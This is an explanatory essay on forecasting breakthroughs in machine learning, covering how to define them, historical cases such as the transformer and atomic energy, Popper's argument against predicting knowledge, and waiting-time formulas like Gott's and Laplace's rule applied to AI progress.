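# Predicting future breakthroughs in machine learning: methods and track record

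## What counts as a breakthrough in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Forecasting breakthroughs in it means assigning probabilities and dates to advances that haven't happened yet. Many long-range predictions about AI include such a forecast, sometimes implicitly. People who expect current methods to stall have to guess when better ones will appear, and those who extend a trend line assume that enough new ideas will arrive for it to continue.

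To check a forecast of a breakthrough, we need to know what would have counted as one. But people use the word for a clever idea, a large jump in performance, or the moment when an advance is widely noticed, and these can happen years apart.

### From neural networks to reasoning models

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. Training adjusts the weights (the network's parameters) to reduce its errors on examples. The idea of a neural network dates from the 1950s. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, large datasets and a lot of computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on how soon AI might get a new approach, dates networks with several layers to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010.

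2010 is one of several defensible years. Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter across a whole image, were recognising handwritten digits in 1989, and AlexNet, the best image classifier of its day, came in 2012. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) mentions both, along with an experiment by Andrej Karpathy. In 2022 he rebuilt the 1989 digit reader at its original size, trained it with a modern procedure, and cut its error rate by 60%. The gain came from refinements to training that lists of landmarks rarely include.

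In the mid-2010s, the standard tool for text was the recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to it. For each word of the translation, the network computes a weight for every position in the source sentence and takes the weighted sum, so it no longer has to compress the whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. The resulting design, the transformer, underlies large language models.

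*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why dropping recurrence mattered in practice. A recurrent network can't compute its state at the tenth word until it has the state at the ninth, so training time grows with the length of the text however many chips are available. The transformer handles all positions at once, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length because it compares every pair of positions.

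From 2018 developers trained transformers on large bodies of general text before giving them any particular job. In this stage, pretraining, the model typically predicts the next word over and over, and its weights shift to make the true word more likely. Pretraining loss is the average penalty for bad predictions on text the model hasn't seen. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls in a regular way as models, datasets and computing budgets grow, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the depth or width of the network hardly mattered within a wide range. A scaling law of this kind has the form

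$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute (the amount of calculation spent on training), $L_\infty$ is a floor that extra compute can't get below, $A$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the remainder shrinks. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured $\alpha$ at 0.093 for small transformers. At that value, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor. Slopes differ between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and not as a theorem. The discovery has two possible dates as well: *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits Hestness and colleagues with predictable scaling in 2017, three years before Kaplan's paper.

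Also in 2020, OpenAI pretrained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters that could attempt new tasks from a few examples in its input. The next step, learning from human feedback, made such models pleasant to use. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) pushes the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Astral Codex Ten dates this step, and chatbots with it, to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

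Reasoning models arrived in 2024. That September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI disclosed little about its training method, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first version, R1-Zero, was trained with rewards computed by simple rules, which checked whether the final answer matched, whether the code ran, and whether the output had the right format. The full model was also trained with rewards for human preferences, but only in the last stage.

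### Breakthroughs and paradigm shifts

A breakthrough can be defined as a new idea or method that lets AI systems do markedly more, or do the same with markedly fewer resources. A paradigm shift is a breakthrough that replaces the approach most of the field uses, as deep learning did. People can disagree about what counts as "new" or "markedly".

The term "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles with familiar methods that they have good reason to expect will work. They ignore or explain away anomalies, the results that don't fit, until the troublesome ones accumulate and scientists lose confidence in their approach, which is a crisis. A revolution follows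 if a rival approach takes over. The new approach solves more puzzles overall but may not solve some that the old one did, which is known as Kuhn-loss.

Kuhn used "paradigm" broadly to mean everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, values, instruments, and even metaphysics. He also used it more narrowly to mean an exemplar, a solved problem so impressive that others model their own work on it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* criticizes Kuhn for basing a theory of how all science works on only five historical examples.

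AI researchers use the phrase "paradigm shift" much more freely. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, opens by saying that AI "is undergoing a paradigm shift" towards large models that developers pretrain once and adapt to many tasks. A few sentences later it acknowledges that these models are based on standard deep learning, which looks like normal science in Kuhn's broad sense of "paradigm". His narrow sense fits better, since GPT-3 and similar models did become the examples that others imitated.

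The transformer also fits Kuhn's full account awkwardly, because no crisis came before it. Vaswani and colleagues described recurrent networks as firmly established at the state of the art, but complained that they were slow to train. The transformer did bring something like a Kuhn-loss, since a recurrent network's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, while the transformer's grows faster.

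### Novelty, effect and recognition

Researchers have tried hard to recover that property. The writer Gwern keeps a bibliography of the attempts, which lists dozens of redesigned attention mechanisms, many of them ingenious. As of mid-2023, he judged that none had superseded the standard transformer outside a few niches. These ideas were new, but up to then they had changed little about what AI systems could do. A count of breakthroughs based on novelty would include many of them.

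A breakthrough's effect is easier to quantify, but estimates vary. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to results from about 230 language models and estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2 times, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They estimate that this gain equals nearly two years of the field's progress in training methods.

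Gundlach and colleagues ran the comparison directly, training transformers against LSTMs, the standard recurrent design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating, they put the gain at about 77 times for the computing budgets of 2017 and 352 times for those of 2023. The reason is that the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. Write $a$ for the LSTM's exponent and $b$ for the transformer's. Setting the two losses above the floor equal and solving for the gain $f$ gives

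$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-a/b}$$

which keeps growing with $C$ whenever $b$ is larger than $a$. The figure of 352 deserves some suspicion, since the experimental models had fewer than 30 million parameters and a small error in either exponent gets magnified over such a distance. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

If an advance's benefits depend on scale, it can be important but look modest when it first appears, because nobody has yet run it at a large enough scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher who tested such a method only on small models would discard it.

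Recognition of a breakthrough can come late for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgement. Astral Codex Ten counts five years from the transformer to ChatGPT, most of it spent on scaling up. Kuhn found it similarly hard to date the discovery of oxygen. Joseph Priestley collected an impure sample without understanding what it was, and Antoine Lavoisier later worked it out. *Scientific Discovery* reports Kuhn's conclusion that the discovery happened some time between 1774 and 1777, and that discoveries in general are "extended episodes". Kuhn made an exception for cases where theory had told scientists what to look for, because they could recognise it as soon as they found it. Machine learning has few discoveries of that sort, but a forecaster can get some of the same precision by writing down a test in advance.

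### Three hard cases

In 2014, attention greatly improved neural translation, but the best available translation stayed about as good as before. On English to French, adding attention raised the BLEU score of Bahdanau's recurrent network from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better. Moses, an older system that assembled translations from stored phrases, scored 33.3.

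The transformer paper, "Attention Is All You Need", was less novel but had a more immediate effect. It credits earlier work with both attention and self-attention, in which the positions of a single text attend to one another, and claims as new only a model that relies entirely on attention. The large version beat every earlier English-to-German system by more than 2 BLEU points, and the smaller one beat Google's recurrent system with about a seventh of the training compute. The transformer easily meets the definition above. Attention, at least in 2014, meets it only when compared with other neural networks, not with the best system of any kind. Someone who cares mainly about where the idea came from could still reasonably date the whole breakthrough to 2014.

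In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples, with their intermediate steps, before each question, without changing the models. The largest models more than doubled their scores on school-level word problems, while models well below about 100 billion parameters gained nothing. To check whether the benefit came only from extra computation, the team had the model print a row of dots in place of the steps, but this didn't help.

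This idea also had precedents. Researchers had trained models on written-out reasoning as early as 2017, and *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) points to "scratchpads", which had models write out intermediate computations. When o1 came out in 2024, the programmer Simon Willison described it in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as a specialised extension of the prompting trick. That seems a fair description of the idea, but it understates the result. Reinforcement learning improved the reasoning itself, whereas prompting drew out what a model could already do, and OpenAI found that performance kept rising with more reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute. Both advances meet the definition, the 2022 one as a new method that needed few resources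 and the 2024 one mostly because of the size of its effect, though a historian who counted by ideas might still record them as a single breakthrough.

**GPT-3.** Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) state in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 used "the same model and architecture as GPT-2", apart from a sparser pattern of attention in some layers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it the same way. The main change was size. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes GPT-3 as 100 times bigger than GPT-2. Its loss was close to what the existing scaling law predicted, but the law did not predict its abilities. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 had scored 4%. GPT-3 scored 14.6% with no examples in its input and 29.9% with a batch of them, which was still below systems built for the task.

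GPT-3 therefore meets the definition's requirement for effect but not its requirement for a new idea, unless making a model larger counts as a method. If it does, the breakthrough is arguably the scaling law, which dates from early 2020 or 2017. Otherwise, GPT-3 wasn't a breakthrough under this definition. A forecaster in 2019 could have been right that no new design was coming and still have been badly surprised by what the next model could do.

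The number of breakthroughs depends on these choices. If a breakthrough must be a paradigm shift, deep learning is the only clear one since 2010, with the transformer as a second if "the field" means work on language. Counting new methods with a marked effect adds chain-of-thought prompting, human feedback, reasoning models and perhaps attention. Counting by effect alone also adds GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten's list has four entries from 2010 onwards and omits attention and scaling laws. As of late 2026, the last breakthrough was two, nine or sixteen years ago, depending on the definition, and any waiting time that a forecaster computes from the record varies accordingly.

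### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually give a probability rather than a yes or no, so a single forecast can't be plainly right or wrong. An event with a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities.

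Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because it is too easy to achieve. Suppose ten yes-or-no questions about AI come due and five resolve yes. Ann said 50% every time, so her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Ben said 80% on five of the questions, of which four resolved yes, and 20% on the other five, of which one did. His calibration is also perfect, and his forecasts are far more useful because they separate likely events from unlikely ones. Cat sorted the questions as Ben did but said 99% and 1%, so her calibration is poor.

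The log score separates them by assigning each forecast a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better.

| | Penalty when on the right side | Penalty when on the wrong side | Average over ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (50%) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ben (80% or 20%) | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Cat (99% or 1%) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

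Cat was on the right side eight times out of ten but still did worse than Ann, because the penalty for her two confident misses outweighed what she gained from the eight hits. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which is a real hazard when forecasting ideas nobody has named.

Scoring a forecast also requires a definite outcome. If a forecaster had given Bahdanau's network an 80% chance of beating Moses on the 2014 English-to-French test, the penalty would depend on which sentences counted. The network lost 28.5 to 33.3 over all the test sentences, for a penalty of 1.61, but won 36.2 to 35.6 on those containing only words in its vocabulary, for a penalty of 0.22.

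## Whether an idea nobody has had can be predicted

In 2013, someone could have written a test for better machine translation without knowing what kind of system would pass it. But they could not have predicted the attention mechanism without describing it, and then the idea would already have existed. The philosopher Karl Popper used this difficulty as the basis for a general argument against predicting history.

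### Popper's argument

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the view that the main job of social science is to predict history, and that it can do so by finding the laws or trends beneath events. Marxism was his best-known example. He had attacked this view since the 1930s, and in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he announced that he had since refuted it outright. The preface also opens the Spanish edition, Popper's *La miseria del historicismo* (1972). The core of the argument has three steps:

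1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we can't predict the course of history.

Two further steps conclude that no theory of history could work the way theoretical physics does, and that historicism therefore collapses.

Popper expected even Marxists to accept the first premise, since it requires only that ideas make a difference, wherever they come from. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the premise with Thomas Malthus, who concluded from finite resources and a growing population that mass starvation would soon be inevitable. Malthus couldn't know what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and limiting births.

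Popper's short argument for the second premise was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He thought this was sound but admitted that it wasn't a proof. Elsewhere he offered a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A machine calculating what it will have discovered by next year would get the answer only after the discovery had happened, too late for a prediction. Popper applied the same reasoning to groups of predictors that forecast one another, and so to whole societies.

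The proof allows one person to predict another's discovery. A laboratory with an unpublished result can often guess what its rivals are about to find. But in that case somebody in the society already has the knowledge, so the guess is not a counterexample to Popper's claim about societies.

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the problem with an example he credited to Popper. Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the hub and the axle, and in doing so invents the wheel. Nobody can therefore predict the wheel in detail before it has been invented.

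MacIntyre thought the future was partly predictable. *Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's summary of the book, lists his four sources of unpredictability as radical new concepts, people's own undecided choices, the strategic character of social life, and pure accident. He also named four sources of predictability, including statistical regularities, which can hold even when nobody can explain them. On that view, inventions might arrive at a fairly steady rate even though nobody can describe the next one.

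### Objections to the premises

The most direct objection to the second premise is that it is true only by definition. David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, points out that Popper defines "future knowledge" as what people will know later and don't know now, so of course nobody knows any of it now. Gordon compares this to a professor who warns a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. Likewise, Popper's definition doesn't show that there will be any future knowledge, and it doesn't rule out correctly guessing what scientists will come to accept.

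Gordon seems right about the logic. He also says he would bet that things we don't know now will influence history, because they so often have. That keeps the premise usable in practice, but it now rests on a generalisation from past surprises, and Popper warned historicists against relying on such generalisations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that a trend, unlike a law, can reverse when the conditions behind it change.

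A forecaster can also guess that an idea will work without knowing that it does. The wheel is a special case, because anyone who understands the description can build one. Many ideas in machine learning are easy to describe, but it is hard to find out whether they work. If one of the dozens of redesigned attention mechanisms in Gwern's bibliography eventually replaces the standard transformer, it will have been in print for years, and a forecaster could have picked it out in advance without inventing anything. MacIntyre's argument covers only concepts that nobody has yet, and these may be a minority of breakthroughs.

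The first premise has a smaller problem. McDonough notes that it refers to "human knowledge" while the second refers to "scientific knowledge", so the conclusion doesn't follow if other kinds of knowledge also influence history. He uses this mismatch to defend the historian Oswald Spengler, who claimed to intuit the destinies of civilisations. The mismatch matters less for machine learning, where the relevant knowledge is mostly technical.

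The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker than either premise. New knowledge can strongly influence history without affecting every part of it. Gordon observes that Popper could be right about future knowledge and a Marxist could still be right that capitalism is doomed, provided that no discovery would save it. Popper accepted a version of this point. He wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge might affect them, and that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under given conditions.

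Popper also set a demanding standard for prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he contrasted conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") with unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. AI research is none of these, so Popper would have rejected any supposed law giving the date of the next breakthrough. But someone who gives a 30% chance of a breakthrough by 2030 isn't claiming to have such a law. A reviewer in *Historical Laws* (1959) complained that Popper had assembled historicism from pieces of different theories, and thought it was premature to announce its collapse. Whether or not that is fair to Popper, probabilistic forecasters are very different from the historicists he attacked.

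Malthus couldn't have described the farming methods of the next two centuries, but he could have given some probability to farmers finding better ones. By leaving discoveries out, he in effect forecast that none would matter. Anyone whose forecast depends on new ideas makes the same assumption if they decline to predict them.

### Content, occurrence, timing and effect

A forecast about a breakthrough can concern its content (what the idea is), its occurrence (whether anyone will find it), its timing, or its effect. The table gives four forecasts someone might have made about machine translation at the start of 2014, a few months before Bahdanau and colleagues published the attention mechanism.

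| Object | Possible forecast | Does the forecaster need the idea? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | For each word it writes, the network will compute a fresh weight for every position in the source sentence | Yes |
| Occurrence | Someone will find a way to avoid compressing the whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers | No, only the problem |
| Timing | They will do so by the end of 2015 | No |
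| Effect | The first network to use the method will translate English to French better than Moses | No |

The first three predictions would have come true. The fourth would have been wrong, because Bahdanau's network scored lower than Moses on the full set of test sentences. A forecaster can be right about an idea but wrong about its results, or the reverse.

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments apply to forecasts of an idea's content, and more strongly the more detailed the forecast is. Mises Wire mentions that some people early in the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. They knew what the device would do and perhaps that it would use electricity, so their forecasts covered occurrence and effect but included little content.

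Occurrence is the easiest of the four to predict safely, because "someone will eventually solve this" can never be proven wrong. The prediction becomes testable only with a deadline, which makes it a prediction about timing too. Numerical methods for predicting timing start from the intervals between past breakthroughs. Forecasters can sometimes predict effect by extending a measured trend, but the further ahead they look, the more the effect depends on other ideas that nobody has had, and Popper's argument applies to those ideas as well.

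### Rutherford and Szilard

The history of atomic energy includes forecasts of all four kinds. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, spoke about splitting atoms at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the next day's London *Times*, which reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

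Reports differ on what Rutherford predicted. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version that applies only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". A cable in the New Zealand newspaper Evening Star, *Marsh of Science* (1933), reported without that qualification that experiments had proved hopes of harnessing atomic energy to be moonshine. In A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, Rutherford adds that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale. The first version correctly described the state of the art in 1933. Eve's version forecast that commercial atomic power would probably never happen, and the nuclear power stations of the 1950s proved it wrong.

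Rutherford had good reasons for the narrower claim. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released a lot of energy, but Badash and colleagues explain that only a tiny fraction of the protons hit anything, so accelerating them all took far more energy than the hits released. James Chadwick, also in Rutherford's laboratory, had identified the neutron in 1932. Nuclei don't repel neutrons, because neutrons have no electric charge.

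Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read a newspaper report of the speech in London. By his own account he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of a way round the problem. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. The reaction would make its own projectiles, so nobody would have to pay to accelerate them. One neutron would lead to two, then four, and after 80 doublings there would be

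$$2^{80} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

of them, about as many as there are atoms in a pound of uranium.

The story may be too neat. Historians dispute the exact date, and Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces the concept to an exchange of ideas between disciplines. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Szilard spent months reading and thinking before he applied for a patent on 12 March 1934. Still, Rutherford's dismissal seems to have spurred Szilard on. Wattenberg (1993) writes in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* that he took it as a personal challenge. If so, Rutherford's forecast helped bring about what it ruled out. McDonough makes a similar point about Marx, whose warnings showed capitalists which of their practices to change.

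Szilard had only part of the idea. He didn't know which element would work, and at first he suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. His patent described carbon and beryllium nuclei exchanging single neutrons and pairs of neutrons, which wouldn't have worked. He was missing fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large fragments, which chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938. Until then, physicists had reasonable grounds for ignoring the patent. Szilard's advantage was that he saw how fission could be used as soon as it was discovered.

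Predictions of the effect were much older and much better. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives "inconceivably more powerful than any we know of", and he was later confident that people would learn to release this energy. By the 1920s physicists could calculate how much there was. Arthur Eddington and Francis Aston noted that four hydrogen atoms, at 1.008 units each, weigh more than the one helium atom they could form, which weighs about 4. About 0.8% of the mass is lost, and Einstein's $E = mc^2$ gives the energy released. Aston calculated in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. He was describing fusion, whereas power stations came to use fission. Physicists could make these predictions without knowing how to release the energy. Badash and colleagues found that fission still came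 as a shock after four decades of such talk.

Timing was mostly guesswork. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, remarkably close to the actual date of early 1934. But he also set the first atomic war in 1956, eleven years after atomic bombs were first used, and he had no method that others could reuse.

Experts' predictions weren't much better even after the discovery of fission. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about the prospects for a chain reaction. Fermi first answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a remote possibility, and finally put it at 10%. In December 1942, Fermi ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago. His 10% forecast has a log-score penalty of 2.30, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast. It was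 still a much better answer than "Nuts!", because it gave Rabi a reason to take the risk seriously.

Rutherford's famous 1933 statement may not have been his honest opinion, in which case it was not really a failed forecast. *Advent calendar #23* summarises a paper by the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford saw how neutrons might release nuclear energy and played it down to delay a terrible weapon. Rutherford did say publicly in 1916 that he hoped nobody would succeed in releasing this energy until people had learned to live in peace. But in a private letter he reassured an old friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old, and that he slept soundly. That letter fits better with real doubt, at least when he wrote it.

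### Discoveries made more than once

The history of science contains some evidence that people can predict that a discovery will happen even when they can't predict what it will be. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. They argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, somebody will combine them. *Invention & Technology* (1990) gives an example from industrial research, describing polypropylene, a common plastic, as the invention of many people in many places at almost the same time.

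The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries (those made independently by more than one person) and suggested in 1961 that in principle all discoveries are multiple. He thought that when a discovery seems to have only one discoverer, it is often because everyone else stopped working on it after the first publication.

People who compile these lists go looking for multiples, so we can learn little from a list of 264 about how common multiples are unless we also know how many discoveries had one discoverer and how many possible discoveries nobody made. Compilers also decide afterwards what counts as the same discovery, and whether Priestley and Lavoisier both discovered oxygen depends on that choice. Merton's point about rivals who stopped work is plausible, and he had examples, but it also lets a discovery with one known discoverer count as support for the theory.

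In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price showed that chance alone could produce a pattern like Merton's. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples are chosen by nobody, 368 by one person, 184 by two, 61 by three and 15 by four. Merton's collection had 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. The match is close, though Price was free to choose the ratio of people to apples. In his model, no particular apple is bound to be chosen.

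The same model gives a reason to expect discoveries in a crowded field. If there are $m$ searchers for every idea within reach, the share of ideas that somebody finds is

$$1 - e^{-m}$$

which is 63% when $m$ is 1 and 95% when $m$ is 3. So a forecaster who sees many capable groups working on one problem has some reason to expect a solution, provided that a solution is within reach. Price could assume that it was, but a forecaster has to judge it, usually without knowing what the solution looks like.

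Simultaneous discoveries are also good evidence only when they are independent. By the time DeepSeek published its training method, o1 had already shown that a reasoning model was possible. DeepSeek's success suggests that a second developer could find the method, but we can't tell whether DeepSeek would have looked for it without o1.

Even a discovery within reach of several groups can take years. Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly caused fission, but mistook the products for new heavy elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed it up. Over the next few years, groups in Berlin and Paris ran similar experiments and also misread their results. By the standard of Ogburn and Thomas, the discovery of fission was due in 1934, but it took more than four years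 longer.

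## Estimating the waiting time from past breakthroughs

A forecaster who can't describe the next breakthrough can still look at how long earlier ones took. The simplest methods use only the time since the last breakthrough, and they grew out of attempts to predict how long things last.

### Lindy's law and Gott's argument

In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) describes visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondering how long it would stand. He assumed that he had arrived at a random moment in its life, which gave him a 50% chance of seeing it during the middle half. In that case, its future would be between a third and three times as long as its past, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall came down 20 years later.

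The same assumption gives a general formula. Let $a$ be a thing's age and $L$ its total lifespan. If an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in $L$, the chance that $a$ is at most a fraction $x$ of $L$ is simply $x$. The thing lasts at least $t$ more years when $a$ is at most $a/(a+t)$ of $L$, so

$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

Setting $t$ equal to $a$ gives one half, which means that the median remaining life equals the present age.

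Lindy's law is the broader rule that a thing's expected remaining life grows in proportion to its age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about predicting comedians' careers. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) distinguishes a version about the average remaining life from one about the median, which is the version Gott's formula uses. The average and the median can't both equal the thing's age at every age, because if the median does, very long lives are likely enough to make the average infinite.

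With no other information, a longer gap since the last breakthrough implies a longer expected wait for the next one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates this with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that erupted 10 minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about them should expect the second to erupt again much sooner. This conflicts with the common feeling that a breakthrough is "due" after a long gap.

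Ord shows that the rule can hold even if nothing about the geyser or the research field is changing. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, so that the chance of none in $a$ years is $e^{-\lambda a}$. If we knew $\lambda$, we could learn nothing about the future from the length of the gap so far. But we don't know it, and a long gap is evidence that it is low. If we start by treating every rate between zero and some maximum $K$ as equally likely, the chance of a gap longer than $a$ is about $1/(Ka)$ once $a$ is large. Dividing the chance of a gap longer than $a+t$ by the chance of one longer than $a$ gives $a/(a+t)$, which is Gott's formula.

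### Nine years since the transformer

Scott Alexander applied this rule to AI on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so the chance of waiting at least three more for an equally important advance was 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he put the 25% point at about five years. He was replying to people who think that AI can't match human abilities without a new paradigm and therefore won't do so for a long time. On his figures, they should still give the new paradigm a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

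The formula also gives a 10% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 81 years, which seems too high for a field with so many people in it. Ord explains that the distribution has this long tail only if the rate of advances could be arbitrarily close to zero. Anyone who is sure that the rate is above some minimum should assign very long waits a much lower probability.

Another problem is that an equal advance may already have been made since the transformer without anyone noticing its importance. If recognition always took five years, as it did from the transformer to ChatGPT, then in 2026 we could be confident only that no such advance was made in the first four years after the transformer. The formula would then give a 5/9 chance, or 56%, that one already exists. The true figure is probably much lower, because AI companies now have the computing power to try a promising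 idea at scale quickly. For the same reason, Alexander expects a shorter delay between invention and use next time.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the early nineteenth century, gives nearly the same answer as Gott's formula. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of a breakthrough, and start by considering every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. After $n$ years without one, the chance in the next year is $1/(n+2)$. After nine such years, the chance of three more is

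$$\frac{10}{11}\times\frac{11}{12}\times\frac{12}{13}=\frac{10}{13}\approx 77\%$$

which leaves 23% for a breakthrough within three years.

The difference between 23% and 25% comes only from dividing time into years. Monthly trials give 24.8%, and three-year trials give 20%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who have each seen a decade without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while the other counts it as ten trials and gets 52%. As the trials get shorter, the estimate from Laplace's rule approaches Gott's.

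### Using more than one past event

A single gap is very little evidence, and the dates of several breakthroughs should do better. Sevilla and Erdil again assume a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$. They start from a prior (a distribution of belief before seeing the data) proportional to $1/\lambda$, because it is the only one that stays the same when the unit changes from years to months. After $n$ events in $T$ years, the updated distribution is proportional to $\lambda^{n-1}e^{-\lambda T}$. Averaging $e^{-\lambda t}$ over it gives

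$$P(\text{none in the next } t \text{ years}) = \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{n}$$

If the forecaster starts the period at a breakthrough, that breakthrough doesn't count towards $n$, because the period was chosen to start there. If there have been no breakthroughs since, $n$ is zero and the formula absurdly predicts that there will never be another. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event, which turns the formula into Gott's. They recommend adding it in every case, though they leave it out of their example with several Chilean earthquakes.

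Alexander's list of landmarks in the development of modern language models runs from neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning models in 2024. In between are networks with several layers (1967), deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017) and human feedback (2022). The table shows what the two formulas give for different readings of this list, as of 2026.

| Record used | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Median wait |
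|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years since reasoning models | 60% | 83% | 2 years |
| 9 years since the transformer | 25% | 53% | 9 years |
| 16 years since deep learning | 16% | 38% | 16 years |
| 3 later advances in the 16 years since 2010 | 40% | 77% | 4 years |
| 4 later advances in the 59 years since 1967 | 18% | 47% | 11 years |

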